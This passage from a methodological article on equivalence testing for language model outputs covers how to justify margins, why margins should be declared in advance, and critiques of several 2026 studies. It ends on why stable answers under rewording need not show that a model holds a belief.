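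To check that their method could detect a strong effect, they swapped the gender in 100 patient descriptions and asked, "Is this patient male?" Llama-3.1-8B's answers changed in 87 percent of cases, compared with about 3 percent for paraphrases. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 96 percent and about zero. This is the best case for a margin based on content, because rewording has a tiny effect compared with a change that should have a large one.

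The two experiments also show why the method is hard to use. A tenth of the effect of a gender swap is 8.7 points on the question about the patient's sex, but only 1.5 points on the diagnosis questions, where gender was not supposed to matter. So the content edit has to be one that should change the answer to the question under study, and many edits may qualify. For the road-charge question, raising the fee to 50 euros a day might cut the yes rate from 70 to 20 percent, while limiting the fee to weekdays might move it by 3 points. The margin would be 5 points with the first edit and 0.3 points with the second.

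The choice of harmless edit also matters. Rewriting patients' messages in more colorful language changed Llama-3.1-8B's advice on self-management more often than a matched paraphrase did, by 17 percentage points, and more often than adding one irrelevant sentence did, by 26 points. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the differences were 2 and 10 points, respectively.

If the content effect is measured on the model under test, a model that overreacts to every change gets a wider margin than one that barely responds. Passing the test therefore supports a relative claim, such as "this model's answers depend at least ten times as much on the size of the fee as on the phrasing", but does not show that the effect of the phrasing is small enough to ignore.

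### The cost of a shift

The most direct way to justify a margin is to work out the consequences of a shift and set the margin where they would change a decision. Isager and Fitzgerald give the example of a company testing whether its sales staff should tell clients that the medium-sized package is the most popular. The company will require this if it raises a branch's monthly sales by more than $10,000, ban it if it lowers them by more than $10,000, and otherwise let branches choose, so the margin is $10,000 in either direction.

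For a model's answers, one common use is prediction. Suppose a researcher measures a yes rate q under one wording, and someone uses it to predict the model's answers to another wording, whose true yes rate is p. The Brier score is a standard measure of error for such forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with yes counting as 1 and no as 0, and lower scores are better. The expected score is

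p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The term p(1 − p) is the error that remains even if the forecaster knows the exact yes rate. The other term is the error added by using the rate from the wrong wording, and it equals d² if rewording shifts the yes rate by d.

A shift of 5 points adds 0.0025 to a forecast's expected squared error, 10 points adds 0.01, and 20 points adds 0.04. If the true yes rate is 70 percent, the unavoidable error is 0.21. A 5-point shift raises the total to 0.2125, which hardly matters. A 20-point shift raises it to 0.25, the score of someone who knows nothing about the model and always forecasts 50 percent.

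Conversely, someone who will accept an added loss of c can set the margin at √c, so a tolerance of 0.01 gives a margin of 10 percentage points. In a study of many questions, the average added loss is the mean squared shift, so an upper bound of 6 percentage points on the root-mean-square shift limits that average to 0.0036.

When the loss rises smoothly like this, there is no particular size at which a shift starts to matter. Koobs and Koning argue against fixed margins for this reason. They show that if the loss never decreases as the effect grows, applying the loss function to an upper confidence bound on the effect gives an upper bound on the loss at the same confidence level. For the road-charge data, the bound on the shift was 7.3 points, so the shift adds at most about 0.005 to the Brier score, with 95 percent confidence.

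Squared error is a poor guide to rare harms. In the earlier example, rewording made dangerous advice six times as common, raising its rate from 0.01 to 0.06 percent, but the excess Brier score is less than one in a million. For rare harms, the margin should limit the number of extra harmful answers or the ratio between the two rates.

### When a small shift reverses a decision

Some people use only whether the yes rate is above or below a threshold. In the earlier fireworks example, the yes rate moved from 52 to 48 percent. That shift is within a 5-point margin and adds only 0.0016 to the Brier score, but anyone who records the majority answer would report that the model supports the ban under one wording and opposes it under the other.

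How much this matters depends on what the threshold is for. Suppose someone will act if the probability of a yes is above t, because the loss is t from acting wrongly and 1 − t from wrongly failing to act. If the true probability is p, the expected loss from making the wrong choice is |p − t|. With a threshold of 50 percent and a true probability of 48 percent, that loss is 0.02, since the two choices are almost equally good. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the expected loss from relying on a probability that is off by d is d²/2. The same error raises the expected Brier score by d², twice this average, so the Brier score suits a researcher who does not know what threshold readers will use.

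The loss is larger when the threshold is a fixed rule. If an auditor certifies only models that refuse at least 95 percent of dangerous requests, a model that refuses 97 percent under one wording and 94 percent under another passes or fails depending on the wording. The developer would care a great deal about this 3-point shift, even though it fits within a 5-point margin.

A researcher who knows the threshold can test whether both wordings fall on the same side of it. This takes a one-sided test at the 5 percent level for each wording, and the researcher can claim that they do only if both tests pass. On the road-charge question, the model said yes in 72 percent of 400 answers to one wording and 70 percent of 400 answers to the other. The lower 95 percent confidence bounds are about 68 and 66 percent, so the majority answer is yes under both wordings. The same data do not show equivalence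 within 5 points.

This test can pass when the shift is large, as it would for the free buses question, where the yes rate fell from 95 to 75 percent. It can also be inconclusive when the shift is tiny, if the yes rate is close to the threshold. Both results are appropriate for someone who needs only the majority answer, but not for someone who needs to know how strongly the model leans.

### How much people's answers move

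Some might argue that the margin should equal the shift that the same rewording causes in human surveys, because it is unfair to expect more stability from a model than from a person.

Rewording a question can shift people's answers a lot. In an experiment published in 1941, the pollster Donald Rugg asked some Americans whether the United States should forbid public speeches against democracy and others whether it should allow them. The two questions are logically equivalent, but among people with an opinion, 54 percent of the first group wanted to forbid the speeches and 75 percent of the second said the country should not allow them. With a margin equal to that 21-point difference, a model's majority answer could change on many questions and the model could still pass the test.

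Human surveys are also noisy, which makes it hard to measure the size of a typical wording effect. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared eight open models with 843 Americans who had rated their support for affordable housing 2 miles and an eighth of a mile from their home, on a scale from 1 to 4. They measured how much more support fell among homeowners than among renters when the housing was nearer. Asking about the nearer housing first changed this owner–renter gap by 0.036 points among the human respondents, with a 95 percent interval from −0.169 to 0.235. The same change of order moved the gap by 0.367 points for one model, Qwen 2.5 14B.

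These figures are about the order of questions, not their wording, but they show the problem. The best estimate of the human effect is close to zero, so a margin set there would be impossibly strict. A margin set at the upper end of its interval would be nearly as large as the owner–renter gap. Cai and colleagues did not compare the human and model effects directly, so they do not claim that the models were more sensitive to order than people.

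Survey and model percentages also measure different things. The shift in Rugg's experiment is a difference between two groups of people, most of whom answered once. A 60 percent yes rate in a survey may come from people who each hold a firm view, while the same rate from a model comes from one system that gives varying answers.

Human data are appropriate for testing whether a model is no more sensitive to wording than people are. The researcher gives the model and people the same two wordings and tests whether the model's shift exceeds the human shift by no more than a small margin. Passing this test shows that the model is about as stable as people, which is weaker than showing that rewording leaves its answers unchanged.

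### Margins taken from the rewordings themselves

Another approach is to ask a question in many ways, measure how much the yes rate varies, and treat any shift within that range as normal. Acharyya and colleagues set their test's tolerance this way. This is reasonable for detecting unusual prompts, but it gives the least stable models the widest tolerance. Using that range as the margin for showing that rewording does not matter is circular, because the effect of rewording determines the margin.

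If the yes rates follow a normal distribution, a margin of two standard deviations from their average includes about 95 percent of rewordings, whether the standard deviation is 1 point or 15. The pass rate is therefore the same for any such model, however much its answers depend on phrasing.

The spread of answers across rewordings is a valid benchmark for judging other effects. Yang and colleagues used it to judge whether a patient's gender mattered more than phrasing. But a test of whether phrasing itself matters needs a margin from another source. This could be the spread measured on a different model, if there are independent reasons to consider that model's answers stable enough.

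### Declaring the margin in advance

An equivalence test limits the risk of falsely claiming equivalence, but this guarantee assumes that the margin does not depend on the data. The simplest way to ensure this is to publish the margin, with the reason for it, before collecting any answers. The published plan should also fix the measure of change, the scale, the significance level, the number of answers and the list of wordings, since a researcher can get a favorable result by changing any of these afterwards.

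Suppose the true yes rates for two wordings are 70 and 60 percent, and a researcher declares a margin of 10 points and collects 400 answers to each wording. The test will wrongly show equivalence 5 percent of the time. But if the researcher widens the margin to 15 points whenever the test fails, the chance of reporting equivalence at either margin rises to about 44 percent. The claim that the shift is under 15 points would be true, but readers who see only the word "equivalent" would not know that the test had failed at the original margin.

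Campbell and Gustafson found in simulations that the rate of false claims rises with the correlation between the margin and the data. They also discuss a European drug committee's advice on changing a margin after the results are known. In the committee's example, a trial has limits of 0.80 and 1.25 and produces an interval from 0.90 to 1.15. The researchers may conclude that the true value lies in the narrower range, and the trial would still count if the regulator later tightened its limits to 15 percent. If the interval had run from 0.75 to 1.20, the researchers could not widen the limits to fit it.

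Campbell and Gustafson point out that this advice seems to reward researchers who declare the widest margin they can and shrink it afterwards. Readers can guard against this by checking what margin the researchers first declared and why they chose it.

A margin declared early can still be too generous. Two trials compared ximelagatran with warfarin, an older drug for preventing strokes, and both met a declared margin of 2 percentage points in the rate of strokes and similar events. Advisers to the US drug regulator judged that margin too generous, and this, together with concerns about liver damage, led the regulator to refuse approval. Because researchers have an incentive to get a publishable result, Campbell and Gustafson recommend that an independent party set the margin. In one proposal, a journal's editors and reviewers would assess it before the study begins.

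*Response drift across frontier large language models* justifies its equivalence margin with a result from the same study. Forty-seven people compared ten models' answers to 62 questions with expert reference answers, and their ratings gave each model a deviation score from 0 to 100 percent. Eight models scored between 77.6 and 80.5 percent, and the other two scored 47.0 and 49.4 percent. The study used a 5-point margin to show that the eight were equivalent. The paper describes this margin as pre-specified, and justifies it by noting that the two groups of models differ by 30 to 48 points across domains, so 5 points is "an order of magnitude smaller".

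That gap is one of the study's own findings, so it cannot have been the reason for a margin fixed beforehand unless pilot work had already revealed it. The figures also don't quite support the argument, because the gap was only 19.2 points in one of the six domains, and 5 points is a sixth of 30, not a tenth. A more useful argument would start from the rating scale. A 5-point difference in deviation is a fifth of a point on the raters' five-point scale, and one can ask people who use such ratings whether that difference matters to them.

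The study repeated the test with margins of 3 and 7 points. All 28 pairs of models passed at 5 points, and 24 passed at 3. The paper describes an unpaired test, but given the variation implied by its own analysis, only about nine pairs would pass such a test at 3 points. A paired test, which compares the models question by question, gives 24 with the average correlation of 0.9 that the paper reports. The equivalence is therefore probably real, but the study probably used a paired test.

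### Verdicts over a range of margins

Reasonable people will disagree about the margin even when it is well justified, so the researcher can declare one margin for the main test and then report the results for several others.

Cai and colleagues did this for their comparison between models and people. Among people, support for the nearby project fell by 0.285 points more for owners than for renters. Their main test checked whether each model's owner–renter gap was within 0.20 points of the human one. Only Qwen 2.5 14B passed, with a gap of 0.242. It also passed with a margin of 0.15, but no model passed at 0.10. At 0.25, Phi-4 14B passed as well.

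The range of margins is informative because 0.20 is large compared with the effect under study. At that margin, a model in which owners and renters differed by only 0.085 points, less than a third of the human gap, could count as equivalent to humans if measured precisely enough. Phi-4, whose gap was about half the human one, passed at 0.25. Requiring a model to reproduce at least half of the human gap takes a margin of about 0.14, which Qwen just meets because its 90 percent interval ends at 0.139.

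A model can fail because it clearly differs from people by more than the margin or because the data are too noisy to tell, and reporting only "pass" or "fail" doesn't distinguish the two. Isager and Fitzgerald recommend three-sided testing, which separates these cases by adding a minimum effect test in each direction to TOST. The result is "within the margin" if TOST passes, "beyond the margin" if the whole 95 percent interval lies above +m or below −m, and "undecided" otherwise. The table applies this to four of the eight models, with 95 percent intervals approximated from the 90 percent intervals that Cai and colleagues published.

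| Model | Difference from human gap (90% interval) | Margin 0.10 | Margin 0.15 | Margin 0.20 | Margin 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.044 (−0.058 to 0.139) | Undecided | Within | Within | Within |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.135 (0.041 to 0.232) | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Within |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.294 (0.203 to 0.380) | Beyond | Beyond | Undecided | Undecided |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.419 (0.290 to 0.542) | Beyond | Beyond | Beyond | Beyond |

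At the declared margin of 0.20, Phi-4, OLMo and Llama all fail the equivalence test, but the data show a difference larger than the margin only for Llama.

If a measure hides the differences people care about, changing the margin won't fix it. Qwen's average gap was close to the human one partly because its errors canceled out. Its gap was 0.044 among Republicans, compared with 0.335 for the human respondents, and 0.500 among independents, compared with 0.326. Applying a margin of 0.15 to each party separately would have led to a different verdict from applying it to the average.

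### Two margins for one question

Suppose a researcher asks a model "Can crabs feel pain?" 1,600 times and "Are crabs able to feel pain?" another 1,600 times. The model answers yes 1,184 times to the original (74 percent) and 1,136 times to the rewording (71 percent). The measured shift is 3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.6 and a 90 percent confidence interval from 0.4 to 5.6.

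The researcher has two uses in mind, and declares a margin for each before collecting the answers.

If a researcher wants to publish a single yes rate to predict the model's answers to either wording, and will accept an increase of 0.01 in the Brier score, the margin is 10 percentage points, the square root of 0.01.

The other use is tracking the model's answers over time. The researcher has asked every earlier version of the model the original question and now wants to switch to the rewording. The researcher reports a change between versions only if the yes rate moves by at least 5 points. The switch alone should not produce a change that large, so the margin is 5 points.

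| Margin | Reason | p-value for equivalence | What the researcher can say |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | Added Brier cost below 0.01 | Below 0.0001 | "The two wordings' yes rates differ by less than 10 points, so either one is a good enough forecast of the answers to the other." |
| 5 points | Smallest change reported between versions | 0.10 | "We have not shown that the new wording can replace the old one without creating an apparent change." |

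Passing the test with a 10-point margin shows equivalence only for these two wordings. If the true shift is 3 points, the researcher would need about 6,200 answers per wording for an 80 percent chance of passing with a 5-point margin. Until the wordings pass with that margin, the safe way to continue the series is to ask the next version of the model both questions.

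## What studies of language models have found with a declared margin

Few researchers who call two sets of language model outputs equivalent say in advance how large a difference they would accept. Singh audited 16 compression claims and found that none had a margin stated beforehand. Six studies from 2026 did set a margin and compare their results with it. Two changed the wording of a text or a prompt, and the other four changed something related, such as the language of a puzzle or an instruction to reason for longer.

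### Rewording a text and rewording a prompt

*GENIE* (2026) presents a score for how novel a story is. For each writing prompt, a language model writes questions, such as whose point of view the story takes. Another model answers them for the story and for a reference set of stories by 21 models, then rates how similar the answers are. A story scores higher the less its answers resemble those for the reference stories. Each story gets separate scores for six features: characters, perspective, plot, setting, social atmosphere and style.

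Such a score should stay the same when someone rephrases a story without changing its content. To check this, the researchers made three paraphrases of each of 100 stories and ran two one-sided tests on the 300 pairs, with 10,000 bootstrap resamples. Their margin was 0.2 standard deviations of the original stories' scores, and they gave no reason for choosing it. The scores for all six features passed. Paraphrasing changed the scores by about 0.01 on average, whereas rewriting one feature of a story, for example by moving it to a space station, changed that feature's score by 0.04 to 0.35.

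The researchers ran the same test on five other measures of novelty or creativity. Three failed, so passing was not automatic. The other two passed, although their reported effects look far too large for a margin of 0.2 standard deviations. The effects were 0.45 for cosine distance, which compares numerical representations of the texts, and 1.25 for compression ratio, which reflects how much a text repeats the wording of others.

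The likely explanation is that the effects and the margin use different standard deviations. The reported effects match the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, but the margin depends on the standard deviation of the original scores. If paraphrasing lowered every story's score by exactly 1 point and the original scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the change would be only 0.1 standard deviations on the margin's scale.

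Compression ratio passed the test of robustness to phrasing, but this still means little because paraphrasing had a larger effect on it, relative to the spread of the changes, than any of the content edits did. It would probably have failed if the margin had been a fraction of the effect of a content edit.

The test also treated the 300 pairs as independent, although each story supplied three of them. If a story's three paraphrases tended to change its score in the same way, the true standard error could be up to 1.7 times the bootstrap estimate. The average changes were so small that the six features might well pass anyway.

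*GENIE*'s result supports the claim that paraphrasing a finished story barely changes its novelty score, but it doesn't show whether a model would write an equally novel story if someone reworded the request.

In *AlienBench*, Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026) asked ten models to invent a creature from another planet. Three judge models checked ten features, such as symmetry and locomotion, and gave a point for each one that differed in kind from those of Earth animals. The baseline prompt was "Imagine a creature that lives on an alien planet. Describe it in detail." Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen wrote five rewordings of it by hand and compared all 15 pairs of the six versions.

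They decided in advance that a pair of wordings would count as stable if it met two criteria:

- The two wordings rank the models in nearly the same order, with a Spearman correlation of at least 0.9. This correlation is 1 when the orders are identical.
- The models' average scores differ between the wordings by no more than 1 point, on average and ignoring direction.

Six pairs met the score criterion, and the only pair that met the ranking criterion was one of those six. The median correlation was 0.75 and the median difference was 1.21 points. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen concluded that anyone who runs the benchmark should use the exact prompt and not compare scores from different wordings.

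The main fault is that Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen compared measured values with the thresholds without allowing for noise. Each model gave only ten responses to each rewording and 30 to the baseline. Under the baseline prompt, the standard deviation of a model's scores between responses was typically about 1.7 points. Two batches of ten responses to the *same* prompt would therefore differ by about 0.6 points on average, more than half of the tolerance. The rankings from two such batches would correlate at roughly 0.8, so even identical wordings would usually fail the ranking criterion. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen acknowledge that noise may have contributed to the failures.

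Their published averages allow a proper equivalence test. Each model counts as one observation in the table, as in the earlier method for many questions, and the table shows TOST applied to the average change from the baseline with a margin of 1 point. With ten models, the cut-off is 1.83 standard errors.

| Rewording | Average difference, ignoring direction | Average shift (90% interval) | Meets the 1-point criterion | TOST at 1 point |
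|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Picture an organism..." | 2.38 | 2.38 (1.89 to 2.86) | No | Not shown |
| B: "Describe, in detail, a creature..." | 0.49 | 0.18 (−0.17 to 0.53) | Yes | Equivalent |
| C: "Imagine a living being that evolved..." | 1.40 | 1.40 (0.83 to 1.97) | No | Not shown |
| D: "Think of a creature..." | 0.95 | 0.45 (−0.24 to 1.14) | Yes | Not shown |
| E: "Envision a creature..." | 0.67 | 0.24 (−0.20 to 0.68) | Yes | Equivalent |

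Rewording D met the 1-point criterion, but the data do not rule out that it raises scores by more than a point. Only rewording B met both criteria. It differed from the baseline by 0.49 points, which is about the difference chance alone would produce between a batch of 30 responses and a batch of ten responses to the same prompt.

Rewording E passed the equivalence test even though it changed the order of the models considerably (correlation 0.66). GPT-6 Astra's score rose by 1.20 points and Qwen3.8 27B's fell by 1.07. The average shift stayed small partly because such changes canceled out.

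Rewording A clearly had an effect, since it raised every model's score. But the models may have been responding reasonably to a slightly different request, because "organism" covers plants and microbes, which have no head or legs, while "creature" suggests an animal.

### What a wide margin allows

In *NOLLI*, all 12 models passed as equally accurate in English and Korean with a margin of 10 points. Unlike *GENIE*, it gives a reason for its margin. The researchers had adjusted each type of puzzle until a reference model's accuracy was within 10 points of 75 percent on the easy versions, 50 percent on the medium and 25 percent on the hard. A gap between languages of less than 10 points is therefore smaller than the tolerance they used to set the difficulty levels.

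The main comparison used 2,400 puzzles in each language. The gaps ranged from 2.7 points in favor of Korean to 5.0 in favor of English. All 12 models passed the equivalence test easily, and the largest p-value was 0.0003 after correction for multiple testing. The researchers left out three models that solved less than 3 percent of the whole benchmark, which was sensible because a model that solves almost nothing in either language will pass any such test.

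The smallest margin that the data support is about 7.4 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which solved 49.5 percent of the puzzles in English and 44.5 percent in Korean. It is about 7.2 points for Qwen3.5-27B and below 4.5 points for the other ten models. With a stricter margin of 5 points, ten of the 12 models would have passed.

A margin of 10 points is also very wide for a weak model. Solar-100B solved 14.7 percent of the English puzzles. It could have lost two-thirds of its correct answers in Korean, falling to 5 percent, and stayed within the margin. Its actual Korean score was 17.4 percent, slightly higher than its English score.

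The same benchmark can detect large gaps between English and Korean, as shown by its puzzles that are not direct translations. In one type, the model decodes a cipher that works on letters in English and on the components of written syllables in Korean. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 74.3 percent of the English ciphers and 5.7 percent of the Korean ones.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, used equivalence testing to argue against a rival theory. They tested 12 models on puzzles that require many exact steps in sequence, such as reordering a list by swapping neighbours. The models did badly on long puzzles, possibly because they prefer to stop reasoning too early or because their architecture makes them lose track of the list.

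Guo and colleagues estimated that if the problem were a preference, a prompt encouraging the model to reason for longer would add more than 10 points to accuracy. It added between 0.6 and 1.2 points, and they reported equivalence within a margin of 5 points.

Ruling out an effect that a rival theory predicts is a good reason for a margin, and 5 points is well below the predicted 10. The justification is weakened because the predictions are, as Guo and colleagues say, their own extrapolations rather than figures that supporters of the rival theory had given. The paper also gives 5 points as the gain that the rival theory implies for a different experiment, in which they trained a model on ideal solutions. They justified that figure by the average gain of 5.7 points that the models in their study made when told how many steps each puzzle needed.

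The 5-point margin is also wide compared with the models' scores. Qwen-2.5-7B solved 17.2 percent of the long puzzles with the ordinary prompt, so a gain of 5 points would mean solving 29 percent more puzzles. Telling this model the correct number of steps gives away part of the solution, but the resulting gain of 3.6 points was still within the margin.

The evidence for equivalence is weaker than one would expect from thousands of puzzles, because the published averages and standard deviations summarise only three runs per condition. Guo and colleagues note that three observations are too few for a bootstrap interval, since they allow only ten distinct resamples. GPT-4o's accuracy was 28.3 percent with the ordinary prompt and 29.1 percent with the longer reasoning prompt. A TOST on the three runs of each gives a p-value of about 0.02, and the same test for DeepSeek-R1 gives about 0.03, so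 both pass narrowly. A test that paired the results puzzle by puzzle would have used far more of the information.

The paper also reports a p-value above 0.35 with its claim of equivalence. This presumably comes from a difference test, because a TOST with a p-value that high would have failed. It is therefore not evidence of equivalence.

### How the measure and the sample affect the verdict

*Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Iyer, Khetharpal and colleagues, 2026) compared two systems that turn written instructions for a customer service center into workflows that software can run. One such instruction is to raise a waiting customer's priority every ten seconds and end the conversation after three minutes. The first system used GPT-5.2, a reasoning model, with a single large prompt. The second combined GPT-5.3-chat, a cheaper model that does not reason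 at length, with a conventional program that builds the repetitive parts of the workflow.

Iyer and colleagues fixed a margin of 5 points in advance and tested both systems on the same 635 instructions. Claude Opus 4.6, acting as judge, accepted 80.6 percent of the cheaper system's workflows and 79.8 percent of the reasoning model's, and the two systems passed the equivalence test. If the two sets of results were independent, the 90 percent interval for the difference would run from about −2.9 to 4.5 points, only just inside the margin. They used a paired test, which was probably more precise.

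The result depends on the measure, however. Iyer and colleagues also had a program check whether each workflow's conditions exactly matched those in the reference. The cheaper system scored 82.2 percent on this check and the reasoning model 87.2 percent. The 5.0-point gap equals the margin, so no equivalence test could pass. The judge may have accepted valid workflows that differed from the reference, or it may have missed real errors. Iyer and colleagues restrict their claim to the judge's score, but a company that needs every condition to be exactly right would care more about exact matches.

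*When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck* shows how much the sample size matters. Many model providers reveal the probabilities of only the most likely next tokens, often the top 20. Researchers use these probabilities to measure calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The paper examines whether the missing probabilities distort that measurement.

For questions with four answer options, limiting which probabilities researchers can see made almost no difference to the calibration error. The researchers ran models on their own servers, where they could see nearly all the probabilities, and compared the error with and without the limit. The differences were never larger than 0.00006 in any of four set-ups, against a margin of 0.02. This was predictable, because the limit can affect the measured confidence only through the probability missing from the four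 answer tokens, and on such questions almost none is missing.

Sneiderman (2026), in *What Your LLM API Isn't Telling You About Token Probabilities*, describes what appear to be the same experiments and adds that the result does not hold for free text, where more than 1 percent of the probability was missing at about one position in five, even with the top 20 tokens visible.

The audit also included three planned comparisons on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. All three used a margin of 0.015 for the change in Brier score, and all three were inconclusive. In the comparison that changed the temperature, the confidence interval excluded zero, so there was evidence of a difference but not enough to tell whether it was larger than the margin.

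An inconclusive result was likely with so few questions. Suppose that a change leaves a model's forecasts the same on 194 of the 198 questions, turns a perfect forecast into a completely wrong one on two, and does the reverse on the other two. The average Brier score does not change, but the standard error of the difference is √4/198, or about 0.010. Multiplying that by 1.645 gives 0.017, which is more than the margin, so these four questions are enough to prevent the test from passing.

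The audit did find some large effects. When a model's answer has several tokens, researchers have to combine the tokens' probabilities into one measure of confidence. Changing how they were combined moved the calibration error by 0.15 to 0.29, at least seven times the margin of 0.02.

### Margins, samples and verdicts compared

| Study | What changed | Tolerance | Sample | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
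| *GENIE* | Phrasing of finished stories | 0.2 standard deviations | 300 pairs from 100 stories | Equivalent on all six features |
| Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen | Phrasing of a prompt | Correlation of at least 0.9 and difference of at most 1 point out of 10 | 10 models, mostly 10 responses per wording | 1 of 15 pairs stable |
| *NOLLI* | Language of puzzles | 10 points | 2,400 puzzles per language | All 12 models equivalent |
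| Guo and colleagues | Prompt to reason for longer | 5 points | 3 runs per condition | All 12 models equivalent |
| Iyer and colleagues | Model and method | 5 points | 635 instructions | Equivalent by the judge's score |
| *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck* | Number of visible probabilities | 0.02 in calibration error | 4 set-ups | Equivalent |
| *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck* | Temperature and two other changes | 0.015 in Brier score | 198 questions | All 3 inconclusive |

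The results depend at least as much on how large the margin is relative to the noise as on what the researchers changed. *NOLLI*'s margin is at least about seven standard errors wide for every model, so translating a puzzle into another language passes easily. The GPQA comparisons had a tight margin and few questions, and none was conclusive. Most of the margins are round numbers, and only the *NOLLI* researchers based theirs on the study's design.

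The equivalence tests that passed also all compare averages, in which opposite changes can cancel out. That hardly matters for *NOLLI*'s comparison of overall accuracy, but it would matter in a test of opinions.

None of these six studies asked models for their beliefs or opinions. The housing study by Cai and colleagues tested stated attitudes against a declared margin, but it compared models with people, not one wording with another. *Response drift across frontier large language models* compared the answers of different models. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen's design is the closest in the table to a test of opinions, because it repeatedly gives the same model several wordings of one request. They collected at most 30 responses from one model for one prompt, while a yes-or-no question can need about 1,440 with a 5-point margin.

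## From stable answers to a claim about belief

A researcher who has shown that rewording barely moves a model's answers will often want to say something stronger, which is that the model believes something. If a model keeps saying yes to road charges however the question is phrased, it is tempting to conclude that it thinks cities should charge drivers. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. The shift between the tested wordings is smaller than the margin.
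2. Those wordings ask the same thing.
3. They represent the wordings the researcher cares about.
4. The answers are stable because something in the model responds to the content of the question.
5. A system whose answers are stable for that reason has a stable belief.
6. So the model has a stable belief about road charges.

An equivalence test can provide evidence only for the first premise, and the other premises need different kinds of evidence. The test passes about 5 percent of shifts that are exactly at the margin. Requiring the test to pass again on fresh answers reduces that to about one in 400.

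### Whether the wordings ask the same thing

A model can be right to change its answer when a rewording changes the question's meaning, and people rarely judge two wordings to mean exactly the same thing. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied models that grade text. Claude 3 Opus wrote four rewordings of each existing grading prompt, and human reviewers checked them. Three annotators then rated whether each pair of prompts set the same task, giving an average of 76 out of 100. The annotators largely agreed, so the 24-point gap probably reflects differences they could see.

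For example, one original question asks, "Is the response understandable?" and its rewording asks whether the response is "clear and easy to comprehend". Subasic and colleagues treat the two as having the same literal content, but a dense legal letter can be understandable without being easy to comprehend. They accept that the rewording may carry an implicature, something a listener infers beyond the literal words. The extra words suggest that clarity is in doubt, which may lead a grader to apply a stricter standard.

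But differences this small probably don't explain the models' behavior. Subasic and colleagues had ten people grade 650 items using the same sets of prompts. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the people scored 0.80. The models scored 0.89 when the prompt stayed the same, but 0.24 across rewordings (the paper's main table gives an average of 0.40). If the rewordings had changed the task much, the people's grades should have diverged too, unless they stopped reading the instructions closely after the first few items.

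For factual questions, a strict rule can settle whether two wordings are equivalent. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested models that answer yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. They kept a paraphrase only if a judge model rated it as having the same answer as the original for every possible X-ray. The judge rejected 93.3 percent of the paraphrases that used negation. For opinion questions, where there are no such cases to check, a researcher can ask whether a sensible person with a fixed view could answer yes to one wording and no to the other.

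Checking that two wordings mean the same thing also matters when the equivalence test passes. If their meanings differ and the model's answers are identical, the model may have missed the difference.

### Whether they are the right wordings

Passing with two wordings, or with fifty similar ones, is weak evidence about phrasings the study left out. In *PSF-Med*, synonym swaps such as "collapsed lung" for "pneumothorax" changed the models' answers 6 to 8 percent of the time, changes of sentence structure 10 to 15 percent, and changes of framing such as "Is there any sign of X?" for "Is there X?" 25 to 35 percent. The models would have looked much more stable if the study had tested only synonym swaps.

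Sadanandan and Behzadan say that this last group preserves meaning. But "any sign of" arguably justifies a yes on weaker evidence, so part of the effect may be legitimate. A strict rule about meaning would exclude such rewordings, and the hardest cases with them. A researcher can report results both for all the rewordings and for only those that every rater accepted. If the model passes only on the second set, readers can look at the excluded rewordings and judge whether they preserve meaning.

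### Stable answers without a view

A model can pass an equivalence test perfectly by answering in a way that has nothing to do with the question. The table gives yes rates for five imaginary models. The opposite question is "Should drivers be able to enter the centre without paying a fee?"

| Model | Original | Rewording | Opposite question | Original, with "no" listed before "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
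| Has a settled view in favor | 90% | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Answers at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always says yes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Always picks the first option | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Always refuses | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The shift between the original and the rewording is zero for all five models. Only the last two columns distinguish the model with a view from the other four.

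Answers can be stable for reasons other than belief, and this problem has come up in published studies. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) gave older models several paraphrases of fill-in-the-blank sentences such as "Homeland premiered on ...". They compared the models with a rule that always gave the most common answer for that type of fact. The rule was 100 percent consistent and 23.1 percent accurate, while the most consistent model, BERT-large, was 61.1 percent consistent and 48.1 percent accurate. In *PSF-Med*, one model answered yes so often on one set of X-rays that the results table omits its scores there. When Alhetelah and Ahmad measured the stability of models' opinions, they allowed the answers yes, no and neither, so a model that always chose "neither" would have looked perfectly stable.

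### The companion test

The remedy is to pair the equivalence test with a second test showing that the answers change when the content does. The null hypothesis of this second test is that the yes rate falls by no more than a set threshold when the researcher asks the opposite question. For a claim that the model has a settled view, 50 points is a reasonable threshold, since a model that answers yes to a question 75 percent of the time and to its opposite 25 percent of the time has exactly that drop.

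Suppose a model answers each question 400 times and says yes 360 times to the original, 352 times to the rewording and 48 times to the opposite question. The first two rates differ by 2 points, with a 90 percent interval from −1.6 to 5.6, so the wordings are equivalent within a 10-point margin. The drop from the original to the opposite question is 78 points, with a lower 95 percent bound of about 74, so the companion test passes too. As with TOST, we can run both tests at the 5 percent level.

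The yes rates for a question and its exact opposite should also add up to about 100 percent. Data from Braun (2025), *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, allow this check. Five models classified legal texts, and the English set had 3,394 items. Braun asked about each item in several ways, including "Do you agree that ...?" and "Do you disagree that ...?"

| Model | Picks the first option when asked neutrally | Yes to "Do you agree?" | Yes to "Do you disagree?" |
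|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 67% | 59% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 80% | 42% | 78% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88% | 75% | 53% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 38% | 92% |
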